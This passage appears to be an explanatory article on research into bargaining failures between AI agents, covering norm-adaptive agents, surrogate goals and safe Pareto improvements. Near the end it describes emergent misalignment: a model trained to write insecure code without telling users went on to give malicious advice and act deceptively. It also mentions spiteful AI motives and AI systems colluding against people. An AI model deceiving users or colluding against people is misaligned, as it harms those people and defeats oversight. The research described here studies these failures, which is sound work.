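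Stastny and colleagues used two learning algorithms. In the first, called LOLA, an agent takes into account how its own behaviour will change what the other agent learns. The second is a form of tit-for-tat. The agent learns one policy that maximises a chosen welfare function and another that punishes its partner, and it switches to punishment when the partner seems to defect. They trained these agents on either the utilitarian welfare function or an "inequity-averse" one, which subtracts a penalty for unequal rewards.

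The agents played repeated versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma and the concert game, and two games in which they move around a grid and collect coins. In the ordinary Coin Game, each agent gains 1 from any coin it takes but loses 2 when the other takes a coin of the first agent's colour, so they do best by leaving each other's coins alone. In the asymmetric version, the agents can collect the most valuable coins only together, and one agent profits more from those coins. An inequity-averse agent therefore sometimes lets the disadvantaged one take a coin for itself.

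Stastny and colleagues compared how agents performed with the partners they trained with (self-play) and with agents from separate training runs (cross-play). In the Prisoner's Dilemma and the ordinary Coin Game, agents typically still cooperated in cross-play. In the two asymmetric bargaining games, cross-play results were slightly worse than self-play results when both agents followed the same rule and much worse when they followed different ones.

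These are the cross-play scores for tit-for-tat agents in the asymmetric Coin Game. A score of 1 means the best possible result under at least one of the two rules, and 0 means complete failure to cooperate.

| First agent's rule | Second agent utilitarian | Second agent inequity-averse | Second agent accepts either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| Inequity-averse | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
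| Accepts either | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

A utilitarian first agent and an inequity-averse second agent score only 0.12, but they score 0.92 if they swap rules. This is probably because each agent originally follows the rule that favours itself, whereas after the swap each follows the rule that favours the other, so neither has much to punish. If so, different ideas of fairness are dangerous mainly when each agent's idea favours itself.

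Stastny and colleagues call agents that accept either rule "norm-adaptive". Such an agent starts with one rule from its list of acceptable rules. If its partner seems to be following another rule, it picks again from the list. It punishes only behaviour it recognises as real defection. In the concert game, coordination broke down only when the two agents' lists had no rule in common.

A flexible agent is at a disadvantage with a stubborn partner because it ends up following whatever rule the partner insists on. In the concert game, a flexible first player gets 2 with a partner that accepts only Stravinsky, while a stubborn first player gets 4 with a flexible partner. If two flexible agents settle on each concert equally often, they average 3 and 1.5. Two stubborn agents get nothing. Each principal therefore does better with a stubborn agent if the other's is flexible, and with a flexible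 agent if the other's is stubborn. This puts the principals in another game of Chicken, over whose agent will be flexible.

Stastny and colleagues prove that this conflict is not limited to their algorithm. Suppose the Bach pair and the Stravinsky pair are both equilibria. If the first player could get more than 2 by playing its Bach strategy against a Stravinsky partner, it would gain by switching away from its Stravinsky strategy, so the Stravinsky pair would not be an equilibrium. By the same reasoning, the second player can get at most 1 from this mismatch. Agents that do better than this against partners with a different rule must be open to exploitation.

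The experiments show what happens when agents follow conflicting rules, but not how often developers would choose such rules. The agents also knew each other's rewards exactly, which real rivals would have reason to hide. People wrote the list of acceptable rules by hand.

### Bargaining between language models

Agents built on large language models have learned from much of the same human writing, so they might share enough conventions to avoid this problem. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 only partly support this. In *GT-HarmBench* (2026), pairs of models that could not communicate chose the same option in 47% of cases modelled on Bach or Stravinsky, close to the 50% expected if each had chosen at random.

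Shared habits don't always help. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026), models knowingly played against copies of themselves. This helped when both had to make the same choice, but when they had to take different roles, it could lead both to follow the same unhelpful habit. Some models did far worse than the equilibrium benchmark in Bach or Stravinsky.

Different models can coordinate without agreeing on what is fair. In *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026), pairs of different models settled on the option that favoured one seat, whichever model occupied it. Such a convention is arbitrary, but it would prevent a clash. However, the favoured option was also listed first, so the models may simply have preferred the first item. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) includes a version of the game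 that swaps the payoffs between the options, which can separate the two explanations.

Different models also worked together reasonably well in *Hanabi*, a card game in which all players share one score. In *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (2026), teams that mixed a stronger and a weaker model scored between what each model scored when playing with copies of itself, whereas older reinforcement learning agents had done much worse with unfamiliar partners. But because *Hanabi* players share a score, they have no conflicting interests over which good outcome to choose.

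Language models that can talk to each other often reach a deal, but not a very good one. In the 160 buying and selling tasks in *From Chats to Markets* (2026), they reached agreement easily but struggled to reach efficient and fair agreements. In *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026), both agents asked for the same amount of a shared resource in 12.5% of rounds, and almost half of those rounds had a suboptimal result because the agents' projects had different needs. Both agents accept an equal split as a norm, which avoids a fight, but they use it instead of finding out what each of them needs.

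Models can also be too accommodating. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025), agents based on GPT-4o typically offered more chips than they asked for, and other language models readily accepted. Agents that calculated their offers by Bayesian methods made the largest gains, even though many of their offers were rejected. Flexibility also had a disadvantage in the concert game, although the accommodating agents here were not choosing between principles of fairness.

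The closest parallel to normative disagreement is a traffic simulation in *Sharing the Road* (2026), where one agent represents automated vehicles and the other represents human drivers. The first agent argues from its higher traffic density and the advantages of automation, while the second appeals to safety, spacing and fairness. They gradually reduced their claims until they agreed in one negotiation, but in another they gave the same kinds of reasons for five rounds and ended in deadlock.

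*Understanding LLM-Based Bargaining of Driving Agents in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic* (2026) reports a related experiment in which 330 of 1,080 negotiations failed. Agents with fairness-oriented goals generally agreed more often than pairs of aggressive agents. Agreement was less common when both sides had the same traffic density, although symmetry should make a fair split easier to find. Perhaps unequal density gave one side an obvious reason to concede.

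Many other breakdowns have different causes. *Who Should Know What?* (2026) describes a negotiation between GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 5 that collapsed over a false claim about costs, an example of a private information problem. In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026), Qwen-3-30B kept 6% of its promises to pay GPT-4.1 for help, while Haiku 4.5 kept all of its own. Enforceable contracts solved the problem of broken promises, as one would expect from Clifton's account of credible commitment.

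So language models fail to coordinate when they prefer different outcomes, but these experiments do not show that conflicting principles of fairness are the usual cause. Stastny and colleagues knew which rule each agent followed because they had trained it on that rule. With a language model, researchers have to infer the rule from what it says and does, and the model may simply be arguing for the side it represents.

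### Whether the real problem is not knowing one's partner

In the comments on Clifton's 2020 post, Rohin Shah argued that equilibrium selection and prior selection are both part of a simpler problem, that an agent doesn't know everything about its partner. The best action depends on who the partner is, and a wrong guess can be disastrous. Shah worried that framing the problem in terms of priors and equilibria would encourage solutions that work only for ideally rational agents.

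Shah also doubted that both agents could have complete beliefs about each other, because the first agent's beliefs would have to include the second's beliefs about the first, and so on without end. The AI researcher Michael Dennis replied that game theorists usually avoid this regress by giving all the agents beliefs about one shared set of possible worlds. Clifton agreed, but took this to mean a common prior. Somebody then has to choose that prior, which is the prior selection problem. Dennis clarified that the agents need only agree on which possibilities exist, not on how likely they are.

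Clifton mainly replied that principals who design agents can reduce the uncertainty by coordinating in advance, so that each agent knows what kind of partner to expect. Dennis distinguished this task from coping when coordination has failed, and thought the easier task would depend on the situation. Dennis also thought it reasonable to find solutions that work for ideal agents before making them robust to error, and pointed out that agents can know a lot about each other and still fail to coordinate.

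The concert game supports both sides. If the first player knows that its partner will always choose Stravinsky, it can choose Stravinsky too and get a payoff of 2 instead of 0, so this knowledge prevents the clash, as Shah expected. But if principals know that other agents will adapt, they have a reason to build agents that won't, and knowing one's partner doesn't determine who should give way.

Language models may also understand an opponent without reliably acting on that understanding. According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), researchers tried to address this problem and improve coordination by having a model predict its partner's move before choosing its own.

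### Whether more capable AIs would solve the problem

A more general objection is that highly capable AIs would work all this out for themselves, since they would lose by fighting. Clifton and colleagues replied in 2022 that even perfectly rational agents can miscoordinate. A rational agent chooses the best action given its beliefs, but those beliefs can be wrong. In the agenda's game of Chicken, an agent that is 95% sure its rival will swerve expects a payoff of 0.45 from driving on and −0.05 from swerving, so it drives on. If both agents are this confident, both drive on and get −10.

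Commitment races show that better ways of making commitments or revealing information would not fully remove this risk. Clifton and colleagues suggest a series of fallback commitments, in which agents whose first demands clash try a second bargaining procedure, then a third if necessary. But some agents might not want a fallback. An agent that would rather punish forever than accept anything but its preferred settlement will behave as if it had made an unbreakable commitment.

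AIs might also become able to start a destructive conflict before they can inspect one another or design more cooperative successors. There is little sign so far that coordination improves automatically with general ability. *GT-HarmBench* found no clear relationship between standard measures of a model's capability and how well the players did together, but the models it covers are far less capable than the systems the objection concerns.

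Another version of the objection is that people should first build AIs that do what they want, and then ask those AIs to solve bargaining. In its 2021 overview, the Center on Long-Term Risk replied that alignment might fail early, in which case those AIs would never exist. Developers under competitive pressure might also move straight to highly capable systems, without a series of weaker ones to help. People would then have to do most of the work on bargaining themselves.

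In its 2022 sequence, the Center on Long-Term Risk restated this dispute as two conditions that must hold for technical work on conflict to make a difference. First, capable AIs must sometimes fail to avoid conflict. Second, "intent alignment", meaning that an AI tries to do what its overseers want, must be either insufficient to prevent such conflict or unnecessary for reducing it.

Intent alignment could be insufficient if well-meaning AIs locked in a bad way of bargaining or gradually corrupted the preferences of the people they served. In that case, it would be enough to give early AIs and their overseers a good starting point, from which they could improve their methods without first making a disastrous commitment. Intent alignment could also be unnecessary if simple changes to training made an AI less spiteful or less risk-seeking, even though it had other goals its developers did not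 intend.

These arguments show that capability alone does not guarantee peace, but they do not show how likely a catastrophic failure is. Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni assumed without argument that the expected losses were large enough to matter. They expected the remaining disagreement to be about quantities, such as how likely different conflicts are and how much work on bargaining would add to work on alignment.

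## Surrogate goals, safe Pareto improvements and CLR's later research

Shared rules and flexible agents make a clash less likely but can't rule one out, so Clifton also considers how to make threats harmless when neither side gives way. A surrogate goal is a goal that an agent adopts so that others will threaten it instead of something the agent, or its principal, really values. In its 2021 overview, the Center on Long-Term Risk gives the example of an agent that comes to care whether anyone presses a harmless button. An extortionist can then threaten to press the button, and if the agent refuses to pay, carrying out the threat does no harm.

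Caspar Oesterheld proposed surrogate goals in 2016 in unpublished work at the Center on Long-Term Risk, according to the center's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*. Tobias Baumann coined the name a year later in the blog post *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*. Eliezer Yudkowsky independently considered something similar. Clifton, who worked from Oesterheld's notes, also mentions a 1990 forerunner by Raub, who discussed how players could change their own preferences to make cooperation possible in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma.

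### How the threat moves to a harmless target

In the agenda's payoff table for threats, a target that gives in loses 5 to the threatener. If the threatener carries out the threat, it loses 2 and the target loses 10. The agenda assumes here that threats are credible. Each side prefers a different equilibrium, and if each plays its part in the one it prefers, the target refuses a real threat and the threatener carries it out.

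Now suppose the target sends a representative with a surrogate goal, which the target itself doesn't care about. The representative dislikes a threat against this goal as much as a threat against the target's true goal.

| Outcome | Target | Representative | Threatener |
|---|---|---|---|
| No threat | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Representative gives in to either threat | −5 | −5 | 5 |
| Threatener attacks the true goal after a refusal | −10 | −10 | −2 |
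| Threatener attacks the surrogate goal after a refusal | 0 | −10 | −1.9 |

Both threats give the threatener 5 if they succeed, but the threatener loses 0.1 less if the harmless threat fails than if the other one does. As long as the target might refuse, the threatener does better by threatening the surrogate goal.

If the representative refuses one threat in five, for example, the threatener expects 3.6 from threatening the true goal and 3.62 from threatening the surrogate goal. The target's expected loss falls from 6 to 4. The remaining 4 comes entirely from giving in, which a surrogate goal does not prevent. Baumann acknowledged this limit in his first post and suggested combining surrogate goals with other defences against extortion.

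The discount also makes extortion slightly more attractive. A threat is worthwhile if the chance of refusal is below 71.4% without the surrogate goal, or below 72.5% with it. A target whose chance of refusing lies between those figures would receive threats only if it had the surrogate goal, so the discount has to be small.

### Obstacles to adopting a surrogate goal

The threatener has to believe that the agent has the surrogate goal. Clifton expects that advanced AI systems won't have goals that others can easily identify, so they would have to show them through their actions. But an agent that spends a lot of effort protecting a harmless button has less left for what it values. The agent could instead use a zero-knowledge proof to show that it has the surrogate goal without revealing how it will respond to a threat.

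The representative must also give in as often as the target would have. Suppose it gives in to 80% of threats against the true goal but only 70% of threats against the surrogate goal. The threatener then expects a payoff of 3.6 from the real threat and 2.93 from the harmless one, so it makes the real threat. If the representative instead gives in more readily to harmless threats, it hands over more resources and attracts more extortion.

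An agent that has adopted one surrogate goal may also want a second to protect the first, then a third, and so on. A threatener has to lose slightly less by carrying out a threat against each new goal than against the one before. If each step reduced that loss by another 0.1, it would reach zero at the twentieth goal, and extortion would be worthwhile even if the target almost never gave in. Clifton also asks how developers could train advanced machine learning agents to reason correctly about which surrogate goal to adopt.

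Private information makes it harder to set the discount. Baumann (2019), in *Surrogate goals and private information*, modelled a case in which only the threatener knows how much it would lose by carrying out each threat, for instance through damage to its reputation. Suppose some threateners would lose 1 by carrying out the real threat and others would lose 3, and the target can't tell them apart. If carrying out the surrogate threat means losing 2.9, only the second group will switch to it. Lowering that loss to 0.9 will get both groups to switch, but it gives the second group a large discount. Threateners in that group would previously have made no threat if the chance of refusal was above 62.5%, and now they are deterred only if it is above about 85%.

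### From surrogate goals to safe Pareto improvements

In 2021, Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer generalised surrogate goals into safe Pareto improvements (SPIs). In their model, each player sends a representative to play a game, and the players can't assign probabilities to how the representatives will play. Before the game starts, the players can give the representatives a new game by changing their options or payoffs. The new game is an SPI if, under some mild assumptions about the representatives, it leaves every player at least as well off as the original game, however the representatives play.

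Anthony DiGiovanni, who wrote the Center on Long-Term Risk's 2026 *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, uses a more general definition. Let *p* be the list of programs, or conditional commitments, that the agents would follow, and let *f* be a rule that changes those programs. Then *f* is an SPI if every agent's payoff under *f*(*p*) is at least as high as under *p*, for every *p* in a given set. The improvement is "safe" because it holds for the whole set, so the agents don't need to predict which programs they will use.

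The war simulator in Clifton's agenda can serve as an SPI. Suppose the two countries can divide the territory worth 10, but the first demands 7 and the second demands 5. These demands are incompatible, so they fight and get 4 and 2. If they have promised to honour a simulated war instead, they make the same demands and still fail to agree, but they expect 6 and 4. If their demands had been compatible, they would not have needed the simulator. Either way, neither country has to accept the other's idea of a fair division, whereas careful commitments require the agents to settle on a split.

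Keeping the demands unchanged also helps because a method that led agents to demand more could cause additional conflicts, and one that led them to demand less could make them easier to exploit.

Surrogate goals fit this pattern, and DiGiovanni shows that the target can use them without changing its preferences. It can adopt a policy of giving in to a harmless threat as often as it would give in to an equally credible real threat that is slightly worse for the threatener to carry out. In Clifton's table, the threatener loses about 5% more by carrying out the real threat. A threatener that doubts the policy may want a larger difference to make up for the risk.

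Agents still have to agree on which SPI to use. In Chicken, two drivers heading for a crash could both swerve, or they could toss a coin to decide who swerves, and either would be better than crashing. If each insists on a different solution, they face the same kind of dispute the SPI was supposed to resolve. Oesterheld and Conitzer call this the SPI selection problem.

### Oesterheld's gap in the argument

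Oesterheld later pointed out a gap in the justification for SPIs. The proof compares the SPI with what the representatives would do by default, but the players could also choose something else. In the threat game, the target might prefer a representative that visibly ignores every threat. If the threatener noticed this in time and gave up, the target would lose nothing, whereas it loses 4 on average with a surrogate goal and a representative that refuses one time in five. Showing that a surrogate goal is better than the default therefore doesn't show that the target should choose it over this third option.

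Oesterheld discusses closing the gap by separating the decisions, so that the agent first adopts a surrogate goal and only then considers other commitments. Another way is to find an SPI that improves on any strategy, including the third option. A target that wants to ignore threats could then keep ignoring them, and the SPI would only change what happens if the threatener goes ahead anyway.

### Renegotiation after a breakdown

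Renegotiation programs follow this second approach. In one of DiGiovanni's examples, two AIs bargain over the values they will give a powerful successor. The first demands a 50% share for its own values. The second demands 80% and will trigger a doomsday device if the first refuses. Their demands are incompatible, so the second AI triggers the device.

Each AI could instead submit a renegotiation version of its program. These programs would make the same demands as the originals, but after the breakdown both would propose to fight for control without doomsday devices. Because the proposals match, the AIs would fight that way. The SPI therefore makes the conflict less destructive but doesn't prevent it. If only one AI has a renegotiation program, that program acts exactly as the original would have.

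DiGiovanni, Clifton and Nicolas Macé (2024) examined when each agent would choose such a program for itself. According to the abstract in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Research* listing, they proved that under mild conditions on the players' beliefs, each player always prefers to use renegotiation. Under similar conditions, each player also prefers a program willing to renegotiate at least to the point where that player gets its lowest payoff from any efficient outcome, meaning one that allows no Pareto improvement.

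In the agenda's game of Chicken, a player's lowest payoff in an efficient outcome is −1, which it gets by surrendering completely and swerving while the other drives on. Two players who would otherwise crash and get −10 each can therefore both count on at least −1, even if they never agree on who should have swerved. They are not guaranteed the 0 that each would get if both swerved.

This low bar also makes the offer safe. If a driver's fallback is no better for its rival than swerving, the rival has no reason to drive on hoping to get it. A more generous offer could reward the rival for driving on.

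The result depends on three assumptions that DiGiovanni wants to relax or understand better. First, the agents choose their commitments independently, so none can move first to influence the others. Unpublished work at CLR suggests that the main argument may hold without this assumption, but nobody has checked it precisely.

The second assumption is about agents that reject the SPI. If an agent offers its fallback only to rivals that don't bargain harder against SPI users, it should expect rivals not to bargain harder, because they would lose the fallback. But a rival might consider only whether the agent uses SPIs, and bargain harder against every agent that does. One of the paper's algorithms also offers a fallback unconditionally, which rivals could exploit. DiGiovanni expects that making the offer conditional would fix this, but hasn't confirmed it formally.

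Finally, agents must be able to verify how their rivals would have responded to other commitments, which is a demanding requirement for any real system. Surrogate goals might require less, since a rival may only have to check that the agent's goals have changed and that the agent has full control over the bargaining.

### Whether protection leads to higher demands

An SPI could encourage agents to demand more, much as insurance can make people careless. An agent that expects a failed negotiation to end in a simulated war rather than a real one has less to lose from a high demand. The SPI itself leaves demands unchanged, but the agent may choose a higher demand before applying it. Its rivals can foresee this and may refuse to take part in the SPI.

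DiGiovanni describes two conditions that could reassure them. "Participation independence" means an agent demands the same amount whether or not its rival joins the SPI. "Foreknowledge independence" means it demands what it would have demanded if it had known in advance that the rival wouldn't join.

An agent can meet the first condition but fail the second. Suppose it demands 60% whatever its rival does, but chose this figure because it expected the rival to join. It would have demanded 50% if it had known the rival would stay out. If the rival then stays out and demands 50%, the demands total 110% and the two fight a real war that they would have avoided if the SPI had not been available.

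Oesterheld raises the same problem over a longer period. People who expect an AI with surrogate goals to manage their resources in 20 years might make riskier decisions in the meantime, including about how to train it. This is a reason to adopt the surrogate goal before setting demands. Someone who sets the demands first knows that any threats will fall on a harmless target, and so lacks the reason for moderation that an agent has when it will itself suffer from threats against the goal.

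DiGiovanni treats participation independence as the better understood condition, because it guarantees that joining the SPI doesn't worsen the rival's bargaining position. It's less clear whether foreknowledge independence is necessary. The answer affects how much of an AI's bargaining its developers would have to leave undecided until the AI has a surrogate goal.

### The 2026 agenda and the plans for 2027

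The 2026 agenda, posted in April, accepts that AIs will probably use SPIs by default, but warns that early AIs or their developers could accidentally rule SPIs out. They might hastily make commitments that are incompatible with SPIs, or remove other parties' reasons to join one.

Even a sensible safety rule could have this effect. DiGiovanni imagines developers who forbid their AI to change its values without human approval. If a war then killed everyone who could approve a change, the AI would be unable to adopt a surrogate goal. The developers could have avoided this by letting the AI adopt surrogate goals without approval when it cannot consult a human.

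CLR plans three kinds of work:

- It will test whether current models recommend commitments that rule out SPIs, or make clear mistakes when reasoning about them. It plans to start with simple conversations and move on to more realistic negotiations between AI agents.
- It will study when agents have reason to join an SPI and how early decisions could prevent this, then use the findings to persuade AI companies to keep the option open. The historical precedents it intends to discuss include single combat in place of battle.
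- It will build a benchmark to find out which parts of SPI research it can delegate to AI assistants. In its experience so far, models have mostly been poor at conceptual reasoning about SPIs, even with a lot of context.

The Center on Long-Term Risk warns that these efforts could also backfire, because training models to avoid ruling out SPIs might make them put off commitments that would have supported SPIs. It also doubts how much tests on current models will reveal about future ones.

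The value of this work depends on how likely AIs are to fail to use SPIs without help, which the agenda does not estimate. If that is unlikely, the conflicts the work might prevent would have to be large for it to be worthwhile.

CLR's other SPI publications in 2026 are mainly theory and planning. CLR lists a guide to building the tests and an analysis of reasons to reject SPIs, such as a wish to signal aggressiveness. Another post argues that the assumption that agents play an equilibrium is confused and hinders SPI research, and recommends working with constraints on agents' beliefs instead. This departs clearly from Clifton's 2020 work on equilibrium selection and partly resembles Rohin Shah's objection to that work. CLR has also published plans for 2027, but says they may change as it gathers more feedback from experts.

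### New attention to the wish to harm

The 2021 overview lists five causes of conflict between intelligent agents. Three also appear in the agenda: uncertainty about the other side's strength or resolve, the inability to make credible commitments, and incompatible commitments. The fourth is misperception, as when an agent punishes a betrayal that never happened. The overview compares this to the false nuclear alarm that the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov faced in 1983. The fifth is that an agent may have no interest in a mutually beneficial agreement, or may even want to harm others.

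The first four can cause a war between AIs that faithfully serve their principals, whereas the fifth could result from a failure of alignment. The fifth would also undermine surrogate goals. Suppose a spiteful threatener gains 0.5 from the target's suffering. It now loses 1.5 instead of 2 by carrying out the real threat, but still loses 1.9 by carrying out the harmless one, so it threatens the true goal.

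The Center on Long-Term Risk looked to human evolution to explain such motives. People may have come to value harming others because doing so punished those who broke agreements, showed a willingness to suffer losses in a dispute, or improved their position relative to competitors or rival groups. The overview suggests that some ways of training AI could create similar pressures, especially when agents learn by competing with one another. In 2023, Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton followed up with a post on making AIs less likely to be spiteful.

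In 2024, Mia Taylor wrote CLR's next agenda, which was about measurement and focused mainly on the deliberate creation of suffering during conflict between advanced AI agents. CLR now lists it as superseded.

Clifton stepped down as executive director in January 2025, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025). Tristan Cook became managing director and Taylor research director. When Taylor left in August, Niels Warncke took over the empirical research. In *2025 Plans*, Taylor and Cook (2025) had already announced that CLR would put most of its research effort into experiments with language models, partly to build relationships with AI companies and government safety institutes.

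Those experiments came to focus on "personas", the characters that language models adopt. CLR researchers helped discover emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task makes a model behave badly in general. In the original experiment, a model trained to write insecure code without telling the user also gave malicious advice and acted deceptively on unrelated subjects.

CLR also led work on a countermeasure called inoculation prompting. Researchers add an instruction that asks for the unwanted trait during training, then remove the instruction afterwards. In a simple test, all the training examples were in Spanish and capital letters. A model trained with an instruction to speak Spanish learned to use capitals but still answered in English.

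CLR is interested in this work because it is concerned about s-risks and considers malicious personas an especially worrying alignment failure. In unpublished experiments, its researchers also tested whether training a model on zero-sum games makes it more spiteful in general. SPIs remained the main subject of CLR's conceptual research in 2025.

### Which later work the agenda influenced

The Center on Long-Term Risk states that Clifton's agenda "remains influential on our current priorities", especially its work on SPIs. The publications support this. Clifton's agenda lists surrogate goals as a research direction, Clifton co-wrote the 2024 paper on renegotiation, and the 2026 agenda's account of surrogate goals builds on joint work with Clifton. The original idea, however, was Oesterheld's and predates Clifton's agenda.

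The link to the persona research is weaker. Clifton asked whether AI systems would learn to punish unfairness at their own expense, and the experiments on spite address a related question. But emergent misalignment was an unexpected finding about language models, and CLR doesn't credit the 2020 agenda with leading to it.

Outside CLR, the work most clearly connected to the agenda is *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a 2025 report from the Cooperative AI Foundation that Clifton co-wrote with Lewis Hammond, Alan Chan and many others. It divides failures among AI systems into miscoordination, conflict and collusion, and lists seven risk factors, including information asymmetries and commitment problems. These two factors are also central to Clifton's agenda, but both come from Fearon's much older explanation of war. Collusion, in which AI systems cooperate against people's interests, is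 almost the reverse of the failures Clifton set out to prevent. The agenda probably had some influence on the report, since Clifton co-wrote it, but the shared subjects alone don't establish this.
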